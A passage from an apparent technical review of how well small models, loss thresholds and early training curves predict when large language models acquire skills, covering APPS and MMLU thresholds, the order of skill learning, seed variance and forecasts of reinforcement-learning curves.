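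An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. For APPS, a difficult programming test that Llama 2 models almost entirely failed, the method put the threshold 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-weight model. Snell and colleagues estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights, 4.6 times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction on.

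### Monitoring a run against a schedule

Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to monitor whether a model is developing skills ahead of or behind schedule. Based on the calculation for the two Pythia models, a monitor that flagged every reversed pair of tasks would raise hundreds of false alarms. It could avoid most of these by checking only the 100 pairs formed by the first ten and last ten of the 91 tasks, since on average fewer than one of those would be in the wrong order. A reversal in one of these pairs, such as a model that could do multistep arithmetic but not copy a word, would be worth investigating.

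Earlier runs help predict later ones. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Showing a language model the curves of related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail, which is much of what a developer would want from monitoring.

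Differences between seeds also make it harder to forecast a large run from small ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the ten runs per size that van der Wal and colleagues released. It tested whether the models could predict the next number in a sequence that had begun to repeat. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million weights, all ten runs learned to do this, but at widely varying times. Some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The paper tested one prompt at a time, so these times are more erratic than those for a whole skill would be.

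The order of learning can also vary with the seed, as Baherwani and colleagues found in an artificial task whose parts were about equally difficult. It is therefore risky to predict when a large run will learn each skill from a single small run. Running several seeds would at least give a range of times at which a skill might appear and a rough estimate of the chance that a model of that size learns it at all, although the chance may be different for a larger model.

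A schedule may also stop applying when the training data changes, because models with equal loss may then differ in ability. Snell and colleagues' work suggests a partial solution, which is to fit a separate curve to small models trained on each corpus. Using this method, they correctly predicted that one version of OpenLLaMA would begin to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than another version trained on different text. However, the developer needs new small runs for each new corpus.

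Later stages of training are even harder to forecast. Liu and colleagues' schedule covers only the first trillion tokens of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The *Tea Leaves* study scored forecasts on a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is a perfect forecast. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best score was 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13.

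The evidence also comes from models well below the frontier. The largest models that Liu and colleagues followed through public checkpoints have 12 and 13 billion weights. Delphi's largest model has 25 billion and took about 10²³ operations to train. Llama-3 70B, released in 2024, took more than 6 × 10²⁴, over 60 times as many, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token. Developers of today's leading commercial models generally publish neither their checkpoints nor the computation they used, so outsiders can't measure the remaining gap or test whether the order of learning holds across it.
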